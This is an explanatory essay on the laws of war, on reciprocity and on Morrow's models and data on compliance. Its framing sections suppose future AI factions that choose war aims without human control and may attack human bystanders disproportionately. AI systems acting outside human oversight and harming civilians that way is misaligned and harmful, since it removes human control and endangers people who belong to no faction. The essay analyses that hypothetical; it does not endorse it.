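# Reciprocity and the laws of war: would fear of retaliation restrain AI combatants?

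## The rules of war and the argument about AI factions

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit what armies may do once a war has begun. They apply equally to both sides, whichever started it. Such rules are very old, but states began writing down the modern ones only in the later nineteenth century. The core of today's law is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which nearly every state has ratified, and two protocols of 1977 that strengthened protections for civilians.

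No police force enforces these rules. Governments often break them but also often keep them, and one leading explanation for their compliance is that each side expects the other to retaliate in kind. A government may refrain from bombing enemy cities, for example, because it expects its own to be bombed in return. This restraint might weaken in a future war in which AI systems made the decisions on both sides. A power with no people of its own may have much less to lose from retaliation, and the humans who live where it fights may then lose the protection that fear of retaliation gives them.

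### Three rules

Distinction is the rule that armies may aim attacks only at combatants and military objects, not at civilians. An artillery officer may shell an ammunition depot but not the market two streets away, even if she is sure that fleeing shoppers would clog the roads and slow the enemy's retreat. A civilian who picks up a rifle and fires on her troops is a lawful target while he does so, but his neighbours are not. Henckaerts lists distinction first among the customary rules in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*. Customary rules bind states, whether or not they have signed a treaty, because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

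The proportionality rule limits attacks on lawful targets. Under Article 51 of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, an attack is unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose an army truck is parked beside a full apartment block, and the only available bomb would destroy the block and kill forty residents. The truck is a lawful target, but bombing it would be a crime. If the target were instead the headquarters of an enemy offensive, the case would be hard, because the article does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a commander who attacks expecting excessive civilian deaths breaks the rule even if nobody is killed.

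The duty of humane treatment requires captors to keep prisoners alive and unharmed. Article 13 of the 1949 *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* forbids captors to kill or mutilate prisoners, use them for medical experiments, or expose them to insults and public curiosity. Under other articles, a prisoner has to give interrogators only his name, rank, date of birth and serial number, and his captors may not hold him at a military site to shield it from attack.

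*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) describes a group of Japanese officers who killed captured airmen during the Second World War. They acted under Japan's Enemy Airmen Act of 1942, which classified air raids on Japan as violations of international law and set the penalty at death or at least ten years in prison. One of the officers, a Colonel Sato, later testified that the Act was an attempt to stop further raids. He said harsh treatment of the airmen would frighten American mothers, who would then start an anti-war movement. The 1949 Convention rules out this reasoning by banning all reprisals against prisoners, meaning otherwise unlawful acts that one side commits to make the other stop its own violations.

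### Whom the rules bind, and who enforces them

The Geneva Conventions apply in full to any armed conflict between states that have ratified them, even if one of those states denies that it is at war. In civil wars, a shorter list of rules in Article 3 of each Convention binds "each party to the conflict", including rebel groups that have never signed the Conventions. Article 3 forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and execution without a proper trial. Customary law fills some of the gaps.

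An AI faction, meaning a warring power in which AI systems make the decisions and the members are not human, does not fit easily into this scheme. It could not ratify a treaty unless other states recognised it as a state. If it fought on the territory of an existing country, the words "each party to the conflict" might cover it, but the states that drafted them in 1949 had human rebels in mind, and it is unclear how a court would read them today. The Convention on prisoners protects "persons" who fall into enemy hands, and on the ordinary reading a captured machine is military equipment.

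Whether the rules formally bind a party may matter less than who can make it obey. In most of international law, enforcement is up to the wronged state. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promoted these treaties and visits prisoners under them, explains in its online casebook why this works badly in war. The victim of a war crime is already fighting the violator, so it has already used force, the strongest response international law used to allow. Its only further step within the traditional scheme is to break the laws of war itself, and states have largely outlawed that because it hurts the innocent and invites retaliation in kind. Outsiders are of limited help. Those that join in tend to pick a side on political grounds or by asking who attacked first, and neutral states put their neutrality ahead of policing the fighting. The United Nations must put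 stopping wars ahead of judging how each side conducts them.

The law makes up for some of this by punishing individuals. In the Japanese case, the verdict came on 29 December 1948, more than three years after Japan's surrender and too late to save any captured airman. The military commission convicted Sato and 24 other officers, sentencing nine of them to death, and acquitted seven. General Douglas MacArthur then commuted sentences on review. The defendants also came from the losing side. A court can try only people who have been arrested, and a victorious army seldom hands over its own officers, so a commander who expects to win has little reason to worry about trials. One who expects to lose may worry, though more immediate concerns may distract him.

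Given all this, warring parties obey the law perhaps surprisingly often. In its 2024 report on the state of the law, the ICRC credits the Conventions with saving countless lives, but concedes that warring parties have often failed to uphold them. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, gave some evidence of the Conventions' benefits on the Just Security podcast. ICRC staff visited 16,000 registered detainees in 2023, which they could do only because warring parties let them in, and sexual violence is almost systematic in some wars but not in others. This variation suggests that the law sometimes makes a difference, although it does not by itself show why some parties behave better.

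### The duty to obey and the reasons for obeying

Two questions are easy to confuse. The legal question is whether an army may break a rule that its enemy has broken. The behavioural question is whether armies do break rules in return, and whether the prospect of this leads both sides to obey them.

Under modern law, a state's duty to follow the rules of war mostly does not depend on whether its enemy follows them. States that ratify the Geneva Conventions undertake to respect them "in all circumstances". The ICRC's study of customary law holds that the obligation "does not depend on reciprocity". The Lieber Institute's *Changing the Paradigm to Rein in Retaliation in Armed Conflict* quotes that passage and notes that international courts have called many of these rules absolute. One exception is that a state that has ratified the Convention on prisoners owes its protections to a non-ratifying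 enemy only if that enemy accepts and applies them. The ICRC explains that reciprocity can affect whether a treaty applies, but not whether a state must respect a treaty that does apply. The other exception is that a narrow class of reprisals against enemy forces remains lawful.

Bryan Peeler, a political scientist at the University of Manitoba, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) that in practice governments still think in terms of exchange, whatever the treaties require of them. Several Western states hesitated to ratify the 1977 protocols because they doubted that irregular fighters would return the favour. Ukraine presents its treatment of Russian prisoners as proof of its good faith and expects the same for its own. In the early 2000s American officials argued over whether to apply the Conventions to captured members of terrorist groups, and in Peeler's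 account both camps assumed that reciprocity mattered. Supporters wanted to protect American soldiers who might be captured, while opponents thought that such an enemy would never reciprocate anyway. This is evidence of how officials talk and justify themselves, which is weaker than evidence of what restrains them. But Droege, whose employer rejects reciprocity as a legal argument, says that in her experience the bargain "If you respect my detainees, I will respect yours" sometimes holds. She also describes wars in which each side's violations encourage the other's and conduct gets worse over time.

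The argument about AI factions is only about how they would behave. Someone can accept that an AI faction would have a duty to spare civilians and still doubt that it would spare them.

### Two kinds of AI combatant

An AI combatant is an AI system that fights, and whether fear of retaliation can restrain it depends largely on whom it fights for. Suppose a human government sends autonomous drones against an enemy's power stations and uses software to pick the targets. The drones have nothing to lose, but the ministers who sent them have cities, families, voters and captured pilots to worry about, and the enemy can reach at least some of these. Retaliation, if it works, restrains the people who decide how to use a weapon, and replacing soldiers with machines does not remove those people. It may weaken the effect in one respect, because a government with fewer soldiers in the field has fewer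 who can be taken prisoner, and so has less to gain from a bargain about prisoners.

A war between AI factions would be different because the AI systems would choose the war aims as well as the targets, and no human government with citizens to protect would control them. Human bystanders, who live where the war is fought but belong to no faction, would be somewhat like villagers between two foreign armies, except that neither army would have civilians at home. No such war has happened and no such faction exists, so what follows is hypothetical.

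In intermediate cases, a government might hand over so many decisions that its ministers merely approve what the software proposes, or an AI faction might have human allies it wants to keep. It is simpler to start with the pure case and then ask what these complications change.

### The argument in premises

The worry about that pure case has three premises and a conclusion.

1. States obey the laws of war mainly because they fear retaliation.
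2. That fear requires a population of one's own that the enemy can harm.
3. AI factions have no human population.
4. So this fear would not make AI factions spare humans.

Here, a government "fears" retaliation when the harm it expects from the enemy's response changes its decisions. An AI system could weigh such harm without feeling anything.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about human governments that can be tested against the record of past wars. The political scientist James Morrow has done the most to defend something like it. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) attributes compliance (conduct that matches the rule, whatever the motive) to treaties that give the warring parties an incentive to enforce them on each other through reciprocity. But his position is more qualified than the premise. In Morrow (2014), the threat of reciprocity enforces restraint "when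 self-control fails", which leaves room for governments that hold back for their own reasons and need the threat only as a backstop. The word "mainly" will therefore be the hardest part of premise 1 to support with evidence.

Premise 2 is a conceptual claim about what retaliation is and what it requires. It is close to true by definition if retaliation means retaliation in kind, which is breaking the same rule against the violator, because nobody can answer the killing of civilians in kind against a power that has no civilians. The premise looks false if retaliation includes other responses. An enemy might answer the killing of civilians by destroying the violator's factories or ending a trade agreement it values. This is linkage, or retaliation in a different matter, and it requires only that the violator have something to lose. The argument is therefore strong against retaliation in kind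 and much weaker against retaliation in general.

Premise 3 is an assumption about the future. The members of an AI faction are by definition not human, but the faction might still have humans it wanted to protect. It might govern some, or rely on human workers for electricity and spare parts. Whether this happens depends on how such factions arise and how much of an economy they could run by themselves, and there are no past cases to study.

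The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. If an AI faction has nothing that retaliation can reach, then fear of retaliation will not restrain it, whatever has restrained human governments. Premise 1 affects how much this matters, because the more that fear of retaliation keeps governments in check, the more important the safeguard that AI factions would lack. Someone who thinks that soldiers spare civilians chiefly out of conscience or discipline can accept the conclusion without much alarm, unless they doubt that AI factions would have either.

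The argument becomes stronger once we ask who would retaliate, which its premises leave out. In an ordinary war, the state whose civilians are killed has both the motive and the means to hit back. When one AI faction kills human bystanders, the victims belong to no warring power, and the rival faction has lost nobody. Even if the killer had plenty to lose, it is unclear who would retaliate. Retaliation protects a group only if an armed party treats harm to that group as harm to itself, or has some other reason to act on its behalf.

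The argument does not predict that AI factions would hunt humans down, since the absence of one restraint is not a motive to kill. The more obvious danger is disproportionate attacks. A faction that wanted to destroy a rival's data centre might have no wish to harm the town around it, but fear of retaliation would give it no reason to choose the smaller bomb. It could still have other reasons. Besides reciprocity, Droege lists several things that influence warring parties: religious and cultural values, the goodwill of the communities among whom they fight, the wish for recognition as a legitimate power, training, and punishment. Some of these, such as the wish for recognition, could in principle influence an AI faction. Others would be harder to apply to one. The final hope expressed in the ICRC casebook is that education will teach everyone that even their worst enemy is a human being who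 deserves respect, but in a war between AI factions the enemy would not be human.

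## What reciprocity is and how it can enforce a rule

Fear of retaliation can restrain a government only if the enemy will be able to hurt it later and will choose to. Whether this is true varies from war to war, but a small model can show what it depends on. Defining reciprocity first helps, because enemies also hold back for other reasons that are easy to mistake for it.

### Kinds of reciprocity

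Reciprocity means answering restraint with restraint and violation with violation. Robert Keohane, in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986), distinguished two forms. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of things of equal value between particular partners, as when two armies each return fifty wounded prisoners. Ramel (2018), in *How to understand international society differently*, adds that the partners complete such an exchange within a limited time. In diffuse reciprocity, nobody keeps a strict account, and each party may treat the others as a group. For example, a state may feed its prisoners well, expecting nothing from its present enemy, in the hope that the custom will survive and protect its own soldiers in a later war against someone else. Keohane writes in a note that such cooperation depends on the group continuing to function, not on what any one member does.

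Diffuse reciprocity relies on a sense of obligation, and enemies at war often feel little of it toward each other. Most theories of how retaliation enforces the laws of war are therefore about specific reciprocity, as is the model below.

Retaliation can be in kind or in a different matter. The second type is called linkage. A state whose city has been bombed might bomb a city in return, or it might seize the violator's foreign bank deposits or arm a rebel movement on its border. Linkage is dangerous because a quarrel over prisoners could turn into gas attacks. Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* (2014) uses the word "firewalls" for barriers that keep retaliation within the issue where the violation occurred. Firewalls stop a small incident from undoing every rule at once, but a state that respects them gives up some of its power to punish.

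### Restraint that only looks like reciprocity

Two armies that drink from the same river will probably both avoid poisoning it. Each would hold back even if the other began dumping waste upstream, because poisoning the water would only make its own position worse. They have a shared interest, and neither side's restraint depends on the other's.

In one-sided deterrence, only one side threatens the other. For example, a nuclear-armed state may warn a weak neighbour that it will destroy the neighbour's whole army after a single gas attack. The threat restrains the neighbour, but the stronger state can mistreat the neighbour's civilians without fearing retaliation. An observer who saw only that neither side used gas might wrongly infer a bargain between them.

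Hostage-holding is closer to reciprocity. The hostage-taker seizes people whom the enemy values and threatens to harm them unless the enemy gives way, often on an unrelated matter. Japan's Enemy Airmen Act applied this principle by threatening captured aircrew in order to stop the bombing of Japanese cities. Keohane considers Shia hijackers' seizure of an American airliner in June 1985. The United States could have responded by seizing innocent Shia hostages. He observes that many ethical doctrines would condemn that even if it could be expected to lead to an agreement. He adds that when adversaries hold themselves to very different standards, one may be unwilling to do what the other does, which makes reciprocity unavailable.

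Reciprocity is harder to distinguish from hostage-taking when both sides hold prisoners, because the prisoners each side holds are then a kind of hostage for the good treatment of its own captured soldiers. It is still reciprocity because each side demands only the treatment it gives.

### The arithmetic of retaliation

Suppose two sides, A and B, fight a war that lasts many rounds, say months. In each round, each side decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to obey a rule such as the ban on bombing civilians. A side that breaks the rule gains *g* in military advantage. The other side loses *l* in military position and *v* through harm to its own people. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratios matter. Let *g* be 2, *l* be 2 and *v* be 6.

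| | B obeys | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −8, B gets 2 |
| **A violates** | A gets 2, B gets −8 | A gets −6, B gets −6 |

If the war lasted a single round, both sides would violate. If B obeys, A gets 2 by violating and 0 by obeying. If B violates, A gets −6 by violating and −8 by obeying. A is better off by 2 if it violates in either case, and the same is true of B, so both end up at −6 when they could have had 0 by both obeying. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

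Repetition changes each side's incentives because a violation in one round can bring retaliation in later rounds. Suppose each side obeys until the other breaks the rule, then violates in every round until the war ends. This threat is believable because a side whose enemy will violate anyway does better by violating too (−6) than by obeying (−8).

How well the threat of retaliation works depends on how much weight each side puts on the future. This weight, δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a loss next month counts nine-tenths as much as the same loss now, and a loss the month after counts 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, as much. δ depends on the chance that there will be another round and on how much the leaders care about it if there is.

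A side that obeys throughout, against an enemy that also obeys, gets 0. A side that violates gets *g* at once and then *g* − *l* − *v* in every later round. The weights on the later rounds, δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, add up to δ/(1 − δ), so violating is worth

*g* + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (*g* − *l* − *v*).

Retaliation deters if this total is zero or less. Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and cancelling terms leaves a simple condition:

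δ ≥ *g*/(*l* + *v*).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 2/8, or 0.25. A government with δ at 0.9 would gain 2 now by violating and then lose the equivalent of 54. At δ = 0.2, the later losses are worth only 1.5, so the government does better by violating.

The threshold is low in this example mostly because *v* accounts for six of the eight points of loss. For an AI faction with no people of its own, *v* would be close to zero. Any further loss the enemy can impose each round, for instance through linkage, would be added to *l* and *v* and lower the threshold.

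Each side is deterred by the harm that it would suffer itself, so the two sides can have different thresholds. If B's bombers can reach only a few of A's towns, A's *v* might be 2, and its threshold would rise to 0.5 while B's stayed at 0.25. At the extreme, the enemy cannot retaliate at all. In 1602 the Duke of Savoy sent an army to scale the walls of Geneva. The Genevans drove it back, took thirteen prisoners, and tried and executed them in a single day, arguing that the men were criminals because the duke had not declared war. Morrow remarks that the Genevans did not have to worry about the Savoyards retaliating.

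If *g* is larger than *l* + *v*, the threshold is above 1, and no amount of patience is enough. Such a side prefers a war in which everyone breaks the rule to one in which everyone keeps it. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a comment on Morrow's book, the legal scholar Eric Posner sees this as one of two ways the law can fail. A state may break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, because it gains from doing so even if the enemy does the same. It may also break a rule that puts the enemy at a disadvantage, because it cannot expect the enemy to comply.

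Retaliation can be temporary. Suppose the victim answers a violation with one round in which both sides violate, and then both obey again. The violator gains 2 now and loses 6 in the next round, so violating brings no net gain if δ is at least 2/6, or about 0.33. In general, the threshold becomes *g*/(*l* + *v* − *g*). This milder punishment works only if the enemy is somewhat more patient, but a single violation no longer ends compliance for the rest of the war.

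### Wars that are nearly over

The value of δ can't exceed the chance that the war continues. If A's generals think there is a 90% chance of still being at war next month, δ can be as high as 0.9. If they think there is an 80% chance that B will surrender this month, δ is at most 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.25. A could therefore spare B's cities for three years and bomb them in the final weeks, even though *g*, *l* and *v* had not changed, because A now expected B to surrender before retaliating.

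A known final round would be worse still. Neither side would fear retaliation in that round, so both would violate. Since both would foresee this, neither would have any future restraint to protect in the round before, and so on back to the first day of the war. Keohane, quoting the political scientist Robert Axelrod on this unravelling, cautions that it depends heavily on assuming perfect information. Even a little uncertainty can make it rational to reciprocate. Wars seldom have an announced end date, so complete unravelling is unlikely. The more realistic danger is that one side becomes confident it is about to win.

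### States at war: Morrow's first model

In the simple game, the war ends by chance and nobody wins. Morrow built a model in which the sides fight for victory and breaking the rules affects who wins. It is one of three linked models; the other two cover soldiers on the battlefield and the discipline of armies. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009), a draft chapter for a colloquium at New York University, gives the mathematics, and a companion chapter explains it in words. The book came out five years later. Its index lists the same three models under the same names and still has an entry for when reciprocity can enforce an agreement not to violate. The structure therefore survived, though Morrow may have adjusted individual payoffs and conditions for print.

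In the model of states, a war is a series of battles, each of which moves the front one step towards one side's total victory. Fighting harms both sides, and either may quit at any time and concede the stakes. Before each battle, each side decides how many of its soldiers will break the rules. Violations raise that side's chance of winning the battle but increase the harm to both.

A side orders everyone to violate if winning this battle rather than losing it would leave it better off by more than the extra cost of violating divided by the resulting increase in its chance of winning. Otherwise, it orders nobody to violate. Ordering only some to violate is never best, because each additional violator adds the same cost and the same benefit.

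The difference between winning and losing a battle grows as victory approaches. An army that must win ten more battles gains little from today's, since it will still need nine. For an army that needs only one more, today's battle may decide the war. The temptation to violate is therefore strongest for a side on the verge of winning. If violating already pays at the start of the war, there is no reason to wait, and the violations should begin on the first day. (The publisher's summary of *Order within Anarchy* reports that violations do tend to occur early.)

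Morrow then asks when a pre-war agreement not to violate could survive. If neither side would gain by violating, they need no agreement. If only one side would gain, reciprocity fails, because that side knows its enemy would be worse off retaliating in kind and so doesn't believe a threat to do so. Submarine warfare in the World Wars comes close to this case, since it helped one side's war effort and offered the other little advantage.

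In the remaining case, each side would gain by violating the rule, whatever the other did. Even here, reciprocity can enforce the rule only if both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual violation. The threat to abandon the rule does not deter a side that would rather fight without it. Morrow shows that this can be true of one side but never of both. Mutual violation makes the war more harmful to both sides, so a side can prefer it only if it improves that side's chance of winning battles, and any such improvement lowers the other side's chance.

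The hardest moment for the agreement is when one side, A, is a single victory from winning. Suppose B's only threat is to violate for one round in return. The condition under which A still keeps the agreement is

(1 − *q*) × (*R* − *M*) ≥ *r* × (1 − *M*) − *d*.

*q* is A's chance of winning the battle if it obeys, *r* is the amount by which violating raises that chance, and *d* is the loss to A from violating. Winning the war is worth 1. If A loses the battle, the war is worth *R* to A if both sides then restrain themselves and *M* if both violate. The left side of the condition is the chance that A loses the battle multiplied by the damage that retaliation would then do. The right side is A's net gain from violating now.

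Suppose *R* is 0.6, *M* is 0.3, *r* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.02, which makes the right side 0.05. If the armies are evenly matched, *q* is 0.5 and the left side is 0.15, so A keeps the agreement. If A is much stronger and *q* is 0.85, the left side falls to 0.045, and A breaks it. To keep the example short, *R* and *M* stay fixed, though in a full solution they would also change as A grew stronger. The stronger side is more tempted to break the agreement because it is less likely to lose the battle, and there is another round in which B can retaliate only if A loses.

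This is less comforting than the simple game, where a threshold of 0.25 looked easy to meet. Retaliation restrains best when the sides are well matched and the outcome is far off, so when one side is winning easily, its enemy's civilians may depend on its goodwill.

### Soldiers on the battlefield

A government that wants to obey the law still relies on soldiers who may break it. In Morrow's second model, soldiers from two large armies meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to obey a rule or break it. For example, when a man comes forward with his hands up, the soldier facing him can accept the surrender or shoot in case it is a trick.

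If both soldiers obey, each gets 0, and if both violate, each gets −1. If only one violates, he gets *T*, the temptation, minus his own reluctance to violate. The soldier who obeyed gets *V*, a negative number that measures his vulnerability. *T* lies between 0 and 1, and reluctance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across each army, so some soldiers would never break the rule unprovoked.

If *T* = 0.2 and *V* = −1.2, a fifth of the soldiers would violate even against an enemy who never did, and being the only one to hold back is slightly worse than a fight in which nobody holds back. Morrow's formulas then give three possible outcomes in which both armies behave alike: about 28% of soldiers violate, about 72% do, or all do. Each outcome sustains itself because, when soldiers expect that share of the enemy to violate, the same share of them finds it worthwhile to violate too. The 72% outcome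 is a tipping point. If soldiers expect slightly fewer violations than that, violations fall towards 28%, and if they expect slightly more, violations rise towards 100%.

The number of soldiers who violate the rule depends heavily on how vulnerable they are if they comply and the enemy does not. At *V* = −0.5, that risk is tolerable, and only about 13% of soldiers violate when both armies behave alike. At *V* = −1.5, the risk is so bad that the only possible outcome is that everyone violates, including those who would much prefer not to.

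Soldiers in this model do not punish anyone. A soldier will almost certainly never meet the same opponent again, so he has no reason to hold back for fear of that man's retaliation, and no chance to retaliate himself. He considers only what he expects in the present encounter, which is why Morrow writes that "strategic expectations, not reciprocity, drive the behavior in this game." The two are hard to tell apart when looking at whole armies, since in both cases violations by one army go together with violations by the other. But a soldier who shoots because he thinks he is about to be shot is protecting himself, not enforcing a rule.

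Expectations are also central to the published book. In its introduction, Morrow retells the story of an American medic known as Doc, who went to rescue a wounded man on the bank of the river Roer, ahead of the American lines. Doc put on his Red Cross bib and stood in the open until the Germans had seen him, and soldiers shouted across the river to arrange a pause. One German kept firing, but Doc brought the man back in a wheelbarrow. In the Pacific, by contrast, a medic named Robert Thobaben refused to paint a red cross on his helmet because he thought it would only give the Japanese a target. He also carried a carbine on patrol, which Morrow counts as a violation in itself. The two men expected the enemy to respond differently to the cross.

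### Armies and their own soldiers

The third model is about how an army controls its own soldiers. The government decides how closely to watch them, and so how likely it is to catch a violator. Watching costs money, and the army loses every soldier it punishes. A soldier weighs the temptation to break the rules against his own reluctance and the risk of punishment.

The government should either watch closely enough to deter every soldier or not watch at all. Suppose again that *T* is 0.2, that punishment lowers a soldier's payoff by 1, and that the cost of detection is average. With no watching, a fifth of the soldiers violate. If the government catches one violator in five, nobody violates, but the expense of watching leaves it exactly as well off as if it had not watched. If it catches one in ten, it does slightly worse than in either case, because it pays for the policing, still has violators,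 and loses the ones it arrests. When detection is cheaper than average, full enforcement is best. When detection is more expensive than average, as it may well be if soldiers will not report their comrades, even a government that dislikes atrocities is better off ignoring them.

These models depend on one another. According to the companion chapter of the 2009 draft, a state's promise means little if the logic of the battlefield pushes its soldiers to break it. The draft's mathematical chapter does not work out how the models connect, but the 2014 book has a combined model. As a rough illustration, adding a one-in-ten chance of punishment in both armies to the battlefield example above reduces the lowest outcome from 28% of soldiers violating to about 11%, and raises the tipping point from 72% to about 89%. An army that disciplines its soldiers therefore also protects them, because enemy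 soldiers have less to fear. But if everyone already expects everyone else to violate, the one-in-ten risk does not help, because a soldier would rather face a small chance of court martial than hold back alone.

### What treaties add

The same armies can settle into very different patterns of conduct, so each side's expectations before the fighting starts matter a good deal. Morrow's theory of treaties starts from this point. In game theory, a pattern lasts only if each party's behaviour is its best response to the others' and all of them expect that pattern. Morrow calls this shared expectation a common conjecture. A treaty can supply one by stating publicly which acts are prohibited and recording who has agreed, but it cannot make a rule work if one side would rather not have it.

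Morrow illustrates the point with ice hockey. Professional players in North America fight often, but they follow an unwritten code under which both players must consent and the fight ends when one of them goes down. International hockey has no such code. Fights there are rare, but in 1987 a junior championship game between Canada and the Soviet Union turned into a brawl involving every player, and officials switched off the arena lights to stop it. Bad breaches of the North American code sometimes lead to suspensions, but fights usually stay limited because both players know the limits and expect each other to keep to them.

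Two armies can observe different limits in war and each believe it is behaving properly. German medics in the Second World War sometimes killed their own dying men to end their suffering, which American medics did not do. Morrow asks what American soldiers would have made of a German medic who did the same for a wounded American in his care. They might well have seen it as murder and responded accordingly. A written rule prevents some of these misunderstandings.

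In Morrow's account, ratification also sorts states by their intentions. The battlefield model suggests why a government planning to break the rules might not ratify, even though ratifying could lull its enemies. When soldiers are very vulnerable, many of them violate the rules only because they expect the enemy to do so. A government that wants its soldiers to fight without restraint therefore wants them to expect enemy violations, and ratifying a treaty would encourage the opposite belief. The published book develops this idea into a formal model in which ratification screens out states that do not intend to comply.

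Japan fits this pattern imperfectly. It never ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, but in early 1942, under pressure from the United States and its allies, it declared that it would apply the convention *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes). The 2009 draft states at one point that Japan had not signed the convention either, but the book's index corrects this to signed but not ratified. In practice Japan came nowhere near complying. The camps lay far behind Japanese lines, so the Allies had no direct way to check whether Japan was keeping its promise.

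### Accidents and false alarms

The repeated game assumed that each side sees exactly what the other has done. In a real war, gunners may hit a hospital because they cannot see its flag, because it stands too close to the front, or because they believe the enemy is misusing the flag to shelter troops. Individual soldiers loot and kill against orders. The people attacked rarely believe that any of this was an accident. Morrow calls the difficulty of judging what the other side is doing "noise", and it makes retaliation much harder to use well.

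Permanent retaliation copes worst with accidents. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance of an accident that looks deliberate. If the first such accident ends all restraint, the chance that the rule survives two years of war is 0.95 to the power of 24, or about 29%, even if neither government ever wants to break it. The threat that looked strongest in the arithmetic would therefore probably end the rule within two years. One round of retaliation is safer, but only if the enemy recognises it as a response. Otherwise the enemy sees a new violation and retaliates in turn.

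A government can also respond too weakly. If an army's soldiers shoot prisoners and the enemy does not respond, the army's commanders may stop trying to prevent more killings. Morrow concludes that retaliation under noise can work but can never be fully effective, and that in some cases the rule will collapse anyway.

The right response also depends on who was responsible. If the enemy government ordered the violation, the response has to come at the level of policy, although the government has probably already decided that it can bear the consequences. If soldiers acted on their own, it makes more sense to press their government to train and punish them than to retaliate against people who weren't involved. It is hard to tell which happened when violations are widespread. Discipline also helps here, because an army that openly court-martials its own looters gives the enemy some evidence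 that the looting was not policy.

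## What the statistical studies of compliance found

If fear of retaliation enforces the laws of war, enemies should tend to behave alike, and more so when both have ratified the treaty (joint ratification). They should also break a rule more often when ordinary soldiers can do so without orders, because it is then hard for the other side to know when to retaliate. Political scientists have tested these predictions against the wars of the twentieth century. Morrow built the broadest dataset, Valentino, Huth and Croco studied the killing of civilians, and Wallace studied the treatment of prisoners. All of them had to infer governments' fears from records of what armies did.

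### How Morrow rated a century of wars

Morrow and his research assistant Hyeran Jo split every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991 into pairs of enemies. The First World War yields 44 possible pairs. They dropped pairs that never fought, such as the United States and Bulgaria, and merged armies that served under one command, such as the Portuguese and the British. Each remaining pair gives two cases, because Germany's treatment of French prisoners, for example, is counted separately from France's treatment of German ones.

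In *Compliance with the Laws of War*, Morrow and Jo (2006) rated each side's conduct on nine issues: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, war at sea, prisoners, the wounded, and declarations of war. For each issue they judged how serious and how frequent the violations were, preferring later histories to wartime newspapers as sources. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score from 1 to 16, and Morrow groups the scores into four levels. Full compliance means no reported violations, high compliance means minor violations or a few major ones, low compliance means frequent major violations, and noncompliance means the side ignored the rule altogether. Of the 947 cases with real evidence, 41% show full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance.

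Each score describes a whole war, so if two armies both killed prisoners, a reader cannot tell from their scores which did so first or whether either was retaliating. Morrow would have liked a list of every violation and every response to it, but armies hide their atrocities, and he judged such a list impossible to compile for even a modest number of wars.

The evidence is also thin for obscure wars. Some ratings rest on a single sentence in a history, or on an inference, such as that a side had probably killed many prisoners if it returned very few after heavy fighting. When Morrow and Jo knew nothing about one side's conduct on certain issues, they assumed that its soldiers had committed some violations against orders, since this happens even in well-disciplined armies. They dropped the pair if they knew nothing about either side. Morrow ran his main analysis three times: counting all cases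 equally, giving more weight to well-documented ones, and leaving out the assumed ratings. The main patterns held each time.

His rule for gas creates a larger problem. A state that had no gas counts as obeying the ban, because Morrow and Jo assumed that any state could have made some, whereas a state without aircraft drops out of the figures on bombing. Some of the good record on chemical weapons therefore comes from states that had none to use.

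Morrow reported his main results in the 2007 article and developed them in the 2014 book. The most detailed figures are in the 2009 draft of the book's statistical chapters. Some of these figures may have changed before publication, but the main findings did not. Morrow still concludes in the book that joint ratification strengthens both compliance and reciprocity.

### Whether enemies behave alike

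Morrow excluded declarations of war, which an enemy cannot answer in kind, and compared the two sides' records on the other eight issues. Enemies had the same level of compliance in 54% of the comparisons and were within one level of each other in 93%. They behaved alike more often than chance would produce, though some agreement is expected because most cases are in the top two levels. If enemies' conduct were unrelated, the shares of cases at each level given above imply that about a third of the comparisons would match exactly and about three quarters would be within one level.

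This similarity might have causes other than reciprocity. A very bloody war, for instance, might brutalise both armies. Morrow therefore adjusts for battle deaths relative to population, relative strength, which side started the war, which side lost, and several other differences.

It is harder to adjust for the fact that each side may be responding to the other. Suppose A starts killing prisoners for reasons of its own and B retaliates. Researchers measuring how strongly A responds to B will see their conduct move together and may wrongly conclude that A was responding to B. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable. Morrow replaces B's actual conduct with a prediction based on facts about B that A's conduct in the war could not have caused, such as whether B was a democracy. If A's conduct still follows the prediction, B's conduct probably influenced A's.

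This method works only if those facts about B affect A only through B's conduct. That is doubtful, because A might treat a democracy's prisoners well in the hope of lenient peace terms, regardless of how the democracy behaved. Morrow also had too few suitable facts to estimate more than one kind of response at a time. He therefore also ran a simpler analysis using B's actual conduct, accepting that it would exaggerate reciprocity, and relied on the patterns that appeared in both analyses.

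The table gives Morrow's instrumental estimates of how many points one side's score worsens for each point by which its enemy's worsens.

| | All cases equal | Weighted by quality of evidence | No assumed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of enemies | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Pairs with joint ratification | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

All six figures are significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result so large less than one time in twenty. Morrow bases his statement that joint ratification roughly doubles reciprocal responses on the difference between the rows. The doubling is approximate because the two rows come from separate calculations, and the top row includes the pairs that had ratified as well as those that had not. In his simpler analysis, joint ratification strengthens the response to plainly illegal violations by about 60%. A cruder check shows no strengthening.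 The average gap between two enemies' levels of compliance is about the same when both had ratified as when neither had, and wider only when one had. Morrow's explanation is that violations were more often minor or legally doubtful without a treaty, which makes the two sides look alike.

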